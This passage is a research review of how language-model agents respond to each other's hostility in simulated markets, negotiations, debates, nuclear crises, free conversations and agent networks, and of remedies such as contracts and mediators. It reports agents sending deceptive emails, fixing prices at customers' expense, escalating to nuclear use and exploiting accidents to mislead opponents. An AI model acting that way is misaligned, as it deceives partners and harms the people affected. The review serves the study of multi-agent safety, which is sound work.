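Li and colleagues studied a simulation in which language models, usually four at a time, run competing vending businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and sets its own prices. The agents can see one another's prices and stock, and can send each other money, products and private emails. Their instructions were to run the business profitably, with no guidance about honesty or collusion. The emails come from 20 of these simulated years and 13 models.

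Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and every run contained some. As mentioned earlier, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.18) when at least one of the last five emails from that partner was misaligned. Some agents may be less honest than others and exchange emails with less honest partners, so Li and colleagues also compared each agent only with itself, which lowered the odds ratio to 1.42.

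The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance starts at 12.6%, multiplying the odds by 1.65 raises it to about 19%, an increase of six or seven percentage points. With the lower ratio, the increase is between four and five points, while a perfect mirror's chance would rise by 100 points.

One misaligned email can affect several replies, though, because it stays among the partner's last five emails. If the two agents write alternately, it raises the chance of misalignment by 6.6 points in each of the next five replies, which adds about a third of a misaligned email on average. An agent's own earlier misalignment raised its odds by about as much as its partner's did. If that effect lasts equally long, each misaligned email leads to about two-thirds of another between the two agents. In a spiral, each would have to lead to at least one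 more, so a burst of misalignment would die out after about two further misaligned emails on average.

This is a rough estimate from observational data, and the true reaction may be stronger. One of the researchers labeled 50 emails by hand and found seven misaligned ones, but the first stage of the automatic classification caught only four of them. Missing that many would make the link between messages and replies look weaker than it is.

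The odds of misalignment also fell by about a tenth every 30 days, to roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year. Some failing businesses left the simulation, but their exit can't fully explain the decline, which also appears within individual agents. Runaway escalation should have made the odds rise. However, Li and colleagues counted misaligned emails without grading their harm, so a shift from small lies to serious threats would not show up in these figures. Agents also reacted more strongly to each other early on, with an odds ratio of 1.97 in the first 180 days.

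Copying is only one possible explanation for the misaligned replies. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, mostly that a payment or delivery had taken place. Li and colleagues had a model read summaries of the senders' reasoning to look for intent to mislead. It confirmed no such intent in the 131 false-claim emails it could check, but found it in 33 of 87 misaligned emails of other kinds. The summaries may omit intentions, but many of the false claims could be honest confusion. If a muddled transaction leaves both agents with wrong records, one false claim will follow another without either agent copying or retaliating.

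Self-interest could also produce some of these emails. The odds of misalignment were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock, which gives an agent a reason to mislead potential suppliers. This result was weaker when other models judged the emails. To distinguish copying from retaliation, a researcher would have to check whether agents answer lies with lies and threats with threats, and whether they respond differently once they learn that a false claim was a mistake.

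Some misaligned replies may be friendly. If one agent proposes fixing prices and the other accepts, both emails count as misaligned, whereas a refusal would not. Part of the association may therefore come from agents agreeing with each other.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Roughly 70 of the 2,583 emails were collusive, about a fifth of the misaligned ones. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 introduced itself to Gemini 3 Pro as a fellow vending operator, suggested that they both charge $2.50 for standard products and $3.00 for water, and offered to share its supplier contacts. In its reasoning, Claude listed contacting this rival about prices and placing an order as priorities for the day, so planning explains the email better than copying does.

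If the sellers keep to such an agreement, they cooperate at their customers' expense. Li and colleagues found some sign that agents act on their misaligned emails. The agents kept 57% of the promises they made in misaligned emails to send money or products, compared with 32% of those in neutral emails. This doesn't show whether they also kept to agreed prices.

Mirroring can keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. Suppose two sellers each pay $1 for a drink, charge $2.50, and split 100 customers a day equally. Each earns $75 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.40 and takes every customer, it earns $140. But if the other copies the new price the next day, they split the customers again and earn $70 each. The first seller gained $65 once and now loses $5 a day, so after 13 days at the matched price it has lost the whole gain. A seller that expects its rival to copy it therefore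 has little reason to lower its price.

A retaliation echo would help customers here. If one seller cut its price to $2.40 by mistake for one day, and each seller then kept copying the other's last price, one of them would charge $2.40 every day afterward. A developer that removed all retaliation between pricing agents might therefore be helping them collude.

Li and colleagues never treat a pricing decision that an agent makes on its own as misaligned, even if it matches a rival's price, so their count would miss collusion through copying alone. They cite two experiments that looked for collusion in the prices. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that simple programs learning by trial and error came to keep prices high without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found the same among language models that could see one another's prices.

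Whether the sellers are copies of one model seems to matter. Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of collusion weakens when agents differ as much as they typically do in real deployments. A market in which every seller uses the same model would lack that protection. The vending emails are inconclusive. Agents from the same provider were more likely to send each other misaligned emails according to GPT-5.6 Terra's classifications, but not according to Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

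### Harsh words and rising demands

Agents can be hostile in what they write, in what they demand, or both. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) recorded the two separately. Two copies of a small open model, Gemma3-12B, bargained over road space, one representing all self-driving cars and the other all human drivers. The agents took turns claiming a share of the road and sent a message with each claim. They reached agreement when their claims added up to no more than the whole road.

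The agents had five rounds, and a share lost a tenth of its value with each round. If they never agreed, each population received a share in proportion to its traffic. With equal traffic, an even split would be worth 50% of the road to each side in the first round but about 33% after a breakdown, so both sides lost if they failed to agree.

The agents agreed in 750 of 1,080 negotiations. Zhou and colleagues looked for a pattern they call conflict escalation, in which one agent dismisses or pressures the other, and the other responds by raising its own claim. It occurred in all 330 negotiations that broke down, but in only about 20 (2.7%) of those that ended in agreement.

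That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because agreement depends on the size of the claims and raising one can itself make a negotiation fail. The agents also had more chances to escalate in failed negotiations, which all lasted five rounds. A negotiation that ended in agreement in the first round could not contain the pattern, because an agent's first claim can't count as an increase. Zhou and colleagues describe their patterns as associations and don't claim that escalation caused the breakdowns.

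In the simulated negotiations, agents replied to confrontational messages in much the same tone whether or not the negotiation eventually succeeded. But after being pressured, they more often lowered their claims in negotiations that succeeded and raised them in those that failed. An agent can therefore reply to a confrontational message in kind and still make the concession that leads to a deal.

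Tone was also a poor guide to an agent's position. Each agent wrote a private note and stated a private target before sending its public message, and the note and the message expressed the same attitude in only 44.5% of turns. The private target often matched the public number even when the attitudes differed. An agent would therefore respond more closely to what its partner wanted by following the partner's public numbers than by copying its tone, which was often a bargaining pose.

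The agents' instructions explain part of the hostility. Zhou and colleagues told some agents to get as much of the road as possible and others to consider both populations. Negotiations generally succeeded more often when at least one agent was told to consider both. An agent told to get as much as possible might raise its claim after any message, friendly or not. Raising a claim in response to a dismissive remark isn't exact copying either, so the agent could be retaliating, following its instruction or using a bargaining tactic.

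Giving an agent a hostile persona also prolongs disagreements. *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) had pairs of agents debate controversial topics until one convinced the other, and gave one agent a polite or toxic persona. The table shows the average number of arguments they exchanged, using the most toxic level at which each model completed enough debates to measure.

| Model | No toxicity | Most toxic level | Increase |
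|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 9.5 | 11.8 | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.7 | 13.4 | 74% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 8.3 | 20.1 | 143% |

Llama's figure is for moderate toxicity because the model refused to produce enough debates at the heaviest level. The other two models did not refuse, but their debates varied far more in length. For Mistral, the standard deviation rose from 3 arguments to 16, so some heavily toxic debates must have been very long.

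Those long debates may have been spirals of insults, but a partner that stayed polite and became harder to persuade could also have lengthened them. If the debates grew longer because replies consistently matched the toxicity they received, we might expect length to rise with each level of toxicity. Mistral's debates, however, were longer under mild toxicity (15.1 arguments) than under moderate toxicity (13.1). Copying could also explain only the partner's response, since the initial hostility came from the persona.

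Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold also report that the toxic agent won more often than its partner. Training that rewards winning debates could therefore make a model hostile even when its partner shows no hostility to copy.

### Nuclear crises without concessions

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested escalation in 21 simulated crises between two fictional nuclear powers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks, to a nuclear strike on the opponent's capital. Payne gave the actions values from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

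At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, which start with a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action they took, returning their forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up only about 7% of their choices. Payne notes that when a side did step down, it reduced its violence but conceded nothing.

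Payne doesn't report how often a side matched or exceeded its opponent's last action, which would be the most direct test of answering in kind. The closest figures he gives are for how opponents responded to nuclear actions and threats. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of 268 actions at the nuclear level, which includes mere signaling, and after 14 or 18% of actions at the level of tactical nuclear use or above, depending on which of his counts one uses. It held its position or escalated after 73% of 285 explicit conditional threats.

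These figures suggest that threats rarely worked, but a side that stays at a much lower level is not answering in kind. The figures also lack a baseline for how often sides stepped down when nobody had threatened them, so we can't tell whether threats made retreat less likely.

GPT-5.2's games provide better evidence, and they count against simple copying. In games without a deadline, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, even when its opponent escalated much more. In one game, it announced that it was considering nuclear weapons when Claude was already using them. An agent that copied its opponent would have matched Claude's escalation within a turn. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained and lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models.

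When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 to 900, and it won six of eight games. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause, but what GPT-5.2 knew about the situation evidently mattered more than its partner's behavior. A developer that tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it much safer than it was.

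Strategy is a good explanation for the overshoot in these games, because the rules rewarded players for exceeding their opponent's action. The side with the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Matching the opponent only kept the balance roughly level. Escalation can help a player as much against a peaceful opponent as against a hostile one, so it isn't necessarily a reaction to anything.

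The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that the side striking first would probably survive while the other faced annihilation. Such warnings could explain why the models made no concessions. Copying might also contribute, since if both agents only copy, neither can concede until the other does, but it can't explain why they started escalating.

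Payne's games between copies show how much this varied from model to model.

| Two copies of | Deadline | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | No | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signaling. In the game between two copies of Claude, one was close to defeat by turn 5 and reasoned that it could not win with conventional forces. Two turns later, it threatened its opponent's cities while the other copy threatened only military forces, and under the rules that difference won it the game. It deliberately escalated further than its partner, so two copies of one model can escalate without mirroring each other. However, there was only one game per model, and the scenarios differed.

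### What single decisions add

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 scenarios in which a state had to decide how far to escalate. The models picked one of five answers, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons, and no opponent responded to their choices. They chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in less than 2%.

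Those results seem much milder than nuclear use in 95% of games, but Payne's figure covers whole games. His games contained about 31 decisions each on average. If each decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Repetition could therefore account for a good part of the difference, and the rest must come from the opponents, the scoring, the scenarios or the models. (Payne's 95% also includes the gravest nuclear threats, which he ranks above tactical use.)

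Jensen and colleagues found that sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike made some models more likely to choose a nuclear option. The rate rose by 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 8 for DeepSeek. The acting state mattered more, with an average rate across the models of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. No opponent had acted in any of these cases, so differences of this size can arise without mirroring or retaliation.

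The benchmark also shows how copies of a model can start to differ. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two copies in the same position could therefore begin a crisis with very different actions by chance. If they tend to answer in kind, each would then be responding to an action unlike its own.

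The lack of concessions in Payne's games may also be partly due to the options available. In a separate check, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options and propose their own. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. Payne's ladder included withdrawals and surrenders, but no step such as "we will pull back 50 kilometers if you do the same". A reciprocator might well prefer that offer to a one-sided concession, so Payne's results don't prove that these models would refuse a mutual one.

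### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne built execution errors into his games. When a side chose an action at the level of nuclear signaling or above, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The side that had the accident learned of it, but its opponent saw only the more severe action.

These accidents are worse for mirrors than the errors discussed so far, because the accidents never make an action milder. Suppose two perfect mirrors both start at nuclear signaling, and each action has a 10% chance of rising by two steps. The level rises by 0.2 steps a turn on average and never comes down. Tactical nuclear use is four steps above signaling, so the mirrors would reach it after about 20 turns, although neither chose to escalate. A contrite agent would avoid this by stepping back down after its own accident.

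Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Two of these accidents took GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation escalated both. Only Gemini chose all-out war.

The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none did. Some planned to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accident might make its opponent believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini intended to use the same impression to secure its territorial gains. Their opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression. Payne compares this with the human tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances.

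The opponents' suspicion was more reasonable than that comparison implies. By Payne's figures, the models' actions went well beyond their announced intentions about 105 times. Even if all 46 accidents were among those cases, the other 59 were deliberate, so an opponent that always assumed the excess was deliberate would have been right more than half the time. Opponents had especially good reason to suspect Claude. Once its actions passed the early nuclear levels, they exceeded its announcements in 60 to 70% of cases.

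A genuine reciprocator in these games would therefore have had little chance to show that it could forgive an accident. It would have had to believe that a partner had acted by accident, even though no partner said so and partners often misled it.

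## Records of agents in open-ended interaction

The scoring in Payne's crises rewarded escalation, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the agents' reactions to each other. Agents that talk with no task and nothing to win don't have that incentive. If their exchanges still intensify, the cause must be how they respond to each other or to their own earlier messages.

### Copies in free conversation

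The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 report on the model's safety tests, describes conversations between two copies of the model given minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit terms, emoji or blank space. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state (an attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points). The company says it did not train the model to behave this way.

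The spiral emoji appeared about 3,000 times across 200 conversations, an average of 15 per conversation. But one conversation contained 2,725 of them, and more than four-fifths of the conversations contained none.

The most extreme endings also depended on the copies having to keep talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual phase.

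For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The table shows four of these models. The ending for Claude Haiku 4.5 is estimated from Anthropic's chart in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the card.

| Model | Most common main topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Ecstatic affirmations and symbols (32%) |
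| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Single emoji (about 65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The blissful ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, compared with 72% for Claude Sonnet 4. The outcome depends so heavily on the model that results for Opus 4 are a poor guide to its successors. But most conversations between copies of the newer models still ended in some kind of repetition.

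The figures also depend on how Anthropic classified the conversations. According to the same notes, consciousness was the main topic in about 35% of Opus 4's conversations in the 2026 analysis. The earlier card's figure of 90 to 100% covers any conversation that turned to consciousness or existence, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

The endings of Mythos Preview's conversations resemble a retaliation echo, with the agents trading goodbyes instead of defections. In one that Anthropic reproduces, one copy promises to let the other have the last word, the other promises the same, and they go on exchanging emoji. If each agent answers every goodbye with another, the conversation can't end. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an outsider's informal test, describes two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that agreed to stop but continued for dozens of exchanges.

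Mirroring would produce this behavior, but so would ordinary politeness. The copies may also have had no alternative, because a model will usually write another message when software prompts it for one, even if it has just said goodbye.

### Why the conversations drift

In *Claude Finds God*, Asterisk interviewed Kyle Fish, the Anthropic researcher who set up the experiments, and a colleague. The colleague said they were only starting to have some guesses about what explained the blissful conversations.

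One proposed explanation is feedback between the copies. Both lean slightly toward warmth and philosophy, and each returns what it receives a little more strongly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to using AI to make a series of pictures, each from the last. Distortions too small to notice in one picture can build up over many, and the series usually ends in grotesque caricature.

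If each message were 5% warmer than the one it answers, the seventh would be about a third warmer than the first, and the 30th about four times as warm. This would explain why copies that were free to leave, and did so after about seven turns, usually stopped before the ecstatic phase. If feedback is the right explanation, a shared leaning toward suspicion or anger could escalate in the same way.

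However, feedback would have to explain only the growing intensity of the conversations, not their topic. In the opening messages that Anthropic reproduces, one copy asks the other about its consciousness or experience before receiving any reply. That is an obvious subject for two AI systems with no task, at least one of which knows that it is talking to another AI.

The intensity might also come from each copy building on its own earlier messages. The decay factor given earlier for a leaning that both copies share is P + R, where P is self-persistence and R is reaction to the partner, so a conversation between them can't show how much each contributes. To separate the two, a researcher has to change or remove the partner.

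As part of a larger experiment in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three copies of the same model talk for 1,000 rounds without a task. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs per model. The groups' vocabulary kept growing, but their subject matter moved away from its starting point for a while and then settled nearby. People discussing the same topics on Reddit covered a wider range of meanings in the same amount of text.

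A single model that received only its own output followed a similar pattern: its output changed quickly at first and then more slowly. A conversation can therefore settle into a narrow range without a partner to copy. The researchers also tried 13 changes to the set-up, including mixing models from different developers, and none reliably broadened the content while keeping it coherent. This counts against explanations that depend on the agents being identical.

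A third possibility is that training makes models too agreeable. Kong and colleagues altered the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which reduced its bias toward compliance by 58%, but its conversations narrowed as much as before. Narrowing is different from growing warmth, though, so reducing agreeableness might still have stopped two copies of Opus 4 from praising each other, even if they stayed on the same subject.

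The researchers also found a possible mechanism inside the same small model. Some of its attention heads, which are components that use earlier text, find a previous occurrence of the current phrase and make whatever followed it more likely to appear again. In 61% of 759 such cases, the repeated text became the model's most probable continuation. The copied text can come from the model's own messages as well as its partner's, so an agent that copies this way could appear to mirror a hostile partner when it was mostly repeating itself.

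In another test in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had a user send the model the word "hi" over and over. The model was confused for about seven turns, then began a story, a series of fun facts or a newsletter and made it more and more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. The user's messages never escalated, so the growth must have come from the model extending what it had already written, possibly encouraged by the user's persistence. In the end, its replies shrank to emoji or the user's own "hi".

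These results make self-persistence a serious alternative to the feedback explanation, although none of the studies tested it on the blissful conversations. A direct test would pair Opus 4 with a scripted partner whose warmth never changes. The model's warmth should level off if the feedback explanation is right, but keep growing if the model is building on its own messages. Researchers could also rewrite only the partner's past messages in a neutral tone, then only the model's, and compare how much each change reduces the warmth of the next reply.

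How to stop a hostile exchange between agents depends on what keeps it going. A calm partner could end the exchange if the agents are reacting to each other's hostility, but might have little effect on a model that is continuing its own angry messages.

### When the opening is hostile or harmful

The prompts for Anthropic's free conversations were neutral and the reported openings were friendly, so those conversations can't show whether two copies that began by insulting each other would become angrier or calm down. The 2025 card describes two other kinds of test with less friendly openings.

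In automated alignment tests, some copies of Opus 4 received specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones. About 13% of these interactions reached the blissful state within 50 turns. Anthropic had not seen any other comparable state, hostile or otherwise. In one interaction, the model began by planning a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases. This case shows that a conversation can drift away from a harmful subject, but because the model was going along with a harmful request rather than exchanging hostility with its partner, it doesn't show that a quarrel would end peacefully.

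The other test did involve insults. A Claude-based agent played 850 simulated users, some of them abusive, and Opus 4 could end the conversation at any time. In an example Anthropic calls representative, the user called the model stupid and worthless. An agent that mirrored tone would have insulted the user back, but Opus 4 apologized and offered to help. After the user insulted it again, it suggested starting afresh and then ended the conversation.

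This is good evidence against automatic mirroring of tone, at least toward someone the model takes for a customer. Developers train models to be patient with customers, but a model dealing with a rival's purchasing agent might be instructed to bargain hard. The system card gives only one full example, so other abusive conversations may have gone differently.

Conversations between copies of a model can also become colder or more competitive. When Kong and colleagues compared the first 30 rounds of their simulations with the last 30, three of four models had become emotionally warmer, but GPT-5.6 Luna had become more detached. GPT-4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 moved in opposite directions on a scale from cooperation to competition, so the language of one of them became more competitive. These results come from a few runs and hand-built scales, but they suggest that the blissful conversations reflect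 the leanings of particular Claude models rather than a general tendency for copies to become friendlier.

*Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes the closest thing to a spontaneous quarrel, in which some copies of Claude disagreed about which of them was really Claude. Two copies of Sonnet 4.5 both refused to give way, but soon recognized that the argument was unproductive and agreed to end it. In another pair, one copy gave in and permanently took on the role of a grateful user. Neither pair exchanged insults, but people tend to publish conversations they find entertaining, so a few examples are weak evidence of how often copies quarrel or how their quarrels end.

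### Hostile comments on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides a much larger record. Agents post, comment and vote, while humans can only watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected just over 1 million posts and nearly 3.2 million comments from 148,335 agents in the network's first month, from January 27 to February 28, 2026.

A small language model, GPT-5.1-nano, labeled each text. It counted a text as conflict only if the text contained confrontational, insulting or offensive language directed at someone else, so ordinary disagreement didn't qualify. Agents' posts contained about as much conflict as human posts on Reddit, but agents' comments contained much less than human comments.

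Feng and colleagues also found that most hostile comments got no reply, and that most of the replies to the others were neutral. They conclude that agents tend to disengage instead of escalating, which is the opposite of what mirroring would produce.

However, agents on Moltbook rarely reply to each other. About 66% of posts received no comments, only 2.9% of pairs of agents commented on each other's content, and just 0.5% of conversations reached a reply to a reply. A hostile comment with no reply may therefore have gone unnoticed. To show that agents avoid hostility, a researcher would have to compare reply rates for hostile and friendly comments in similar threads. The neutral replies are better evidence, because those agents responded without returning the insult.

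Conflict was also more common in threads that began with it:

| Start of the thread | Later comments with conflict after a calm start | After a hostile start |
|---|---|---|
| The post | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| The first comment | 11.1% | 25.9% |

Feng and colleagues describe this as contagion. The increases are 10 and 15 percentage points, whereas the rate for an agent that mirrored its partner perfectly would rise by 100 points. The odds of conflict were about 4.3 times as high after a hostile post and 2.8 times as high after a hostile first comment. Both associations are stronger than the one in the emails between vending businesses.

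Even so, hostility at these rates would soon die out. Suppose half of all hostile comments drew one reply each, which is more than the record suggests, and a quarter of those replies were hostile. Each hostile comment would then lead to an average of one-eighth of a new hostile comment, far below the average of one needed for a lasting spiral. A network on which agents had to answer every message could be more dangerous, because the low reply rate provides much of the protection here.

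The subject of a thread could also explain why its comments turned hostile together. During the month, posts for trading a token called mbc-20 flooded the network, and on February 9 they made up 96% of all posts. Agents in communities unrelated to the token complained about the flood, including in some communities it had not reached. When several agents object to the same spam, their comments may sound alike without any agent copying another. Feng and colleagues compared threads that happened to start differently, but measuring contagion would require adding a hostile comment to randomly chosen threads and leaving similar ones alone.

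It is also unclear how much of this behavior was the agents' own. Feng and colleagues cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which traced many of the network's viral episodes to humans. An owner who told an agent to pick fights would add hostility that did not come from mirroring. The evidence that the labels are accurate is also weak. The researchers checked their automatic labeling method against the token posts, which have a recognizable format, so the check shows that the method can spot a format but not that it can tell an insult from a joke.

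### Loops and spreading behavior in deployed agents

Agents that can send email and run programs can do damage without being hostile. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. Four agents running on Kimi K2.5 shared one chat server, and two running on Claude Opus 4.6 shared another, so the agents on each server were copies of one model. One of the paper's eleven cases involved looping that wasted resources.

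Two agents can fall into a loop if they treat every message as needing an answer, as the copies of Mythos Preview did with their goodbyes. By default, the software behind these agents prompts each one every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If two agents answered each other at every check, they would exchange 96 messages a day, or 1,344 in two weeks, and their owners would pay for each one. In this deployment, the checks often failed and people initiated most of the agents' actions, but better software would make such loops easier to sustain.

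Shapira and colleagues also report that unsafe practices and defamatory claims spread from agent to agent. The agents could have been copying each other, but they could also have trusted what another agent told them or judged that a practice was useful. The researchers also list a case in which agents coordinated over suspicious requests, so caution may spread in the same way. They were looking for failures and chose representative cases, so their report can show that something happens but not how often.

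## Tests of remedies

A remedy can change the agents or the situation in which they meet. Making cooperation more profitable should influence a reciprocator, but it may not affect an agent that perfectly mirrors its partner. Some remedies don't depend on this difference because they remove the agent's ability to make the hostile move.

### Changing the game

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Under repetition, the same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, partners change every round, but players can see what a new partner did in its last three rounds. A mediator is a third party that makes a player's move on request, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. A contract requires players to pay one another depending on their moves.

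The models played four dilemmas with neutral names for the moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In a public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a shared pool. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from $2 to $5, and the seller with the lower price gained at the other's expense, so each had a reason to undercut the other down to $2. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided whether to share the returns.

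Six models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each received a prompt to maximize its own points. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this percentage equals the share of cooperative moves.

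| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four | All four, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | Not run |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | Not run |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
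| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Repetition worked much better with two players than with three. In a group of three, neither a mirror nor a reciprocator can aim its reply at one partner, so an agent that defects to punish one also harms the other, who may have done nothing wrong.

Under reputation, a defection on a partner's record could be an attack or a fair punishment. To tell which, a reciprocator would need to know how the victim had behaved, which the fuller record showed. The models did worse on average with the fuller record, although in the prisoner's dilemma it helped in two of the five settings that Tewolde and colleagues tried. There is little sign that these models used the extra information to judge partners more fairly.

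The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. Repetition, mediators and contracts all still worked very well. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models lost users, and the little cooperation there was almost disappeared. Only the mix of models changed in this simulation, and the models themselves didn't learn. The result shows that under these three mechanisms users would have little reason to prefer the less cooperative of the six models, but it doesn't rule out a new model trained to exploit them.

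The experiment also did not reverse any moves by accident, so repetition may look safer than it is.

### Why a contract needs less from the agents

Whether repetition encourages cooperation depends on the partner's disposition, because the reward for cooperating now is the partner's cooperation later. That reward disappears if the partner never forgives or doesn't react at all. A contract rewards cooperation immediately, whatever the partner's disposition.

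Suppose the payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, but each player that cooperates receives 3 points from the other. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 3 points whatever the partner does, while defecting earns 2 or 1. Any payment above 2 points makes cooperation the better move in both cases, so the agent doesn't have to trust its partner, guess its intentions or expect to meet it again. Tewolde and colleagues use a contract of this form to prove that selfish players can sustain cooperation.

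But the agent has to care about its payoffs, and a perfect mirror doesn't. After one mistaken defection, two mirrors under this contract would still alternate, earning 3 and 2 in turn. Their average of 2.5 is the same as without the contract, because the payments only move points between them. The contract does remove a partner's reason to exploit a mirror, since defecting against a cooperator now earns 2 points instead of 5.

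A mediator can do more for agents that mirror. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both hand over their moves, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Once both have handed over their moves, their tendency to copy each other no longer affects the result. The agents' principals could agree in advance to use the mediator, so that the agents never have to decide whether to use it. In CoopEval, the models made that decision themselves, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator.

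Contracts were easier for the models to use, but they introduced a new risk. The agents proposed and voted on the contracts themselves, so a badly worded one could favor some players. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's result varied greatly between repetitions, but it shows that agents can be exploited through the terms of a contract instead of through moves in the game.

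Real contracts would also need someone to establish who did what. An agent whose cooperative message got lost would have to pay as if it had defected, unless the contract made an exception for faults. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that mechanisms like these could help agents collude. Two sellers could use a contract to punish whichever one lowers its prices.

### Steering a model's internal activity

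Researchers can also change an agent's disposition while it runs, using a method called steering. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait or idea, then add or subtract that pattern. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so an agent's owner could not use it on the agent's partner.

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, steered Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, toward different personality traits. The model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. Agreeableness had the largest effect. The table gives median cooperation rates, with a perfect mirror (after its opening move) for comparison.

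| Situation | Perfect mirror | Unsteered model | Steered toward agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner always defects | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Random partner has just defected | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Random partner has just returned to cooperation | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The unsteered model was harsher than an agent that mirrors its partner, because it kept defecting after a partner returned to cooperation. Steering fixed this, but the steered model cooperated equally often whether a random partner had just defected or just returned to cooperation. Steering seems to have made the model more cooperative overall without making it better at distinguishing the two situations.

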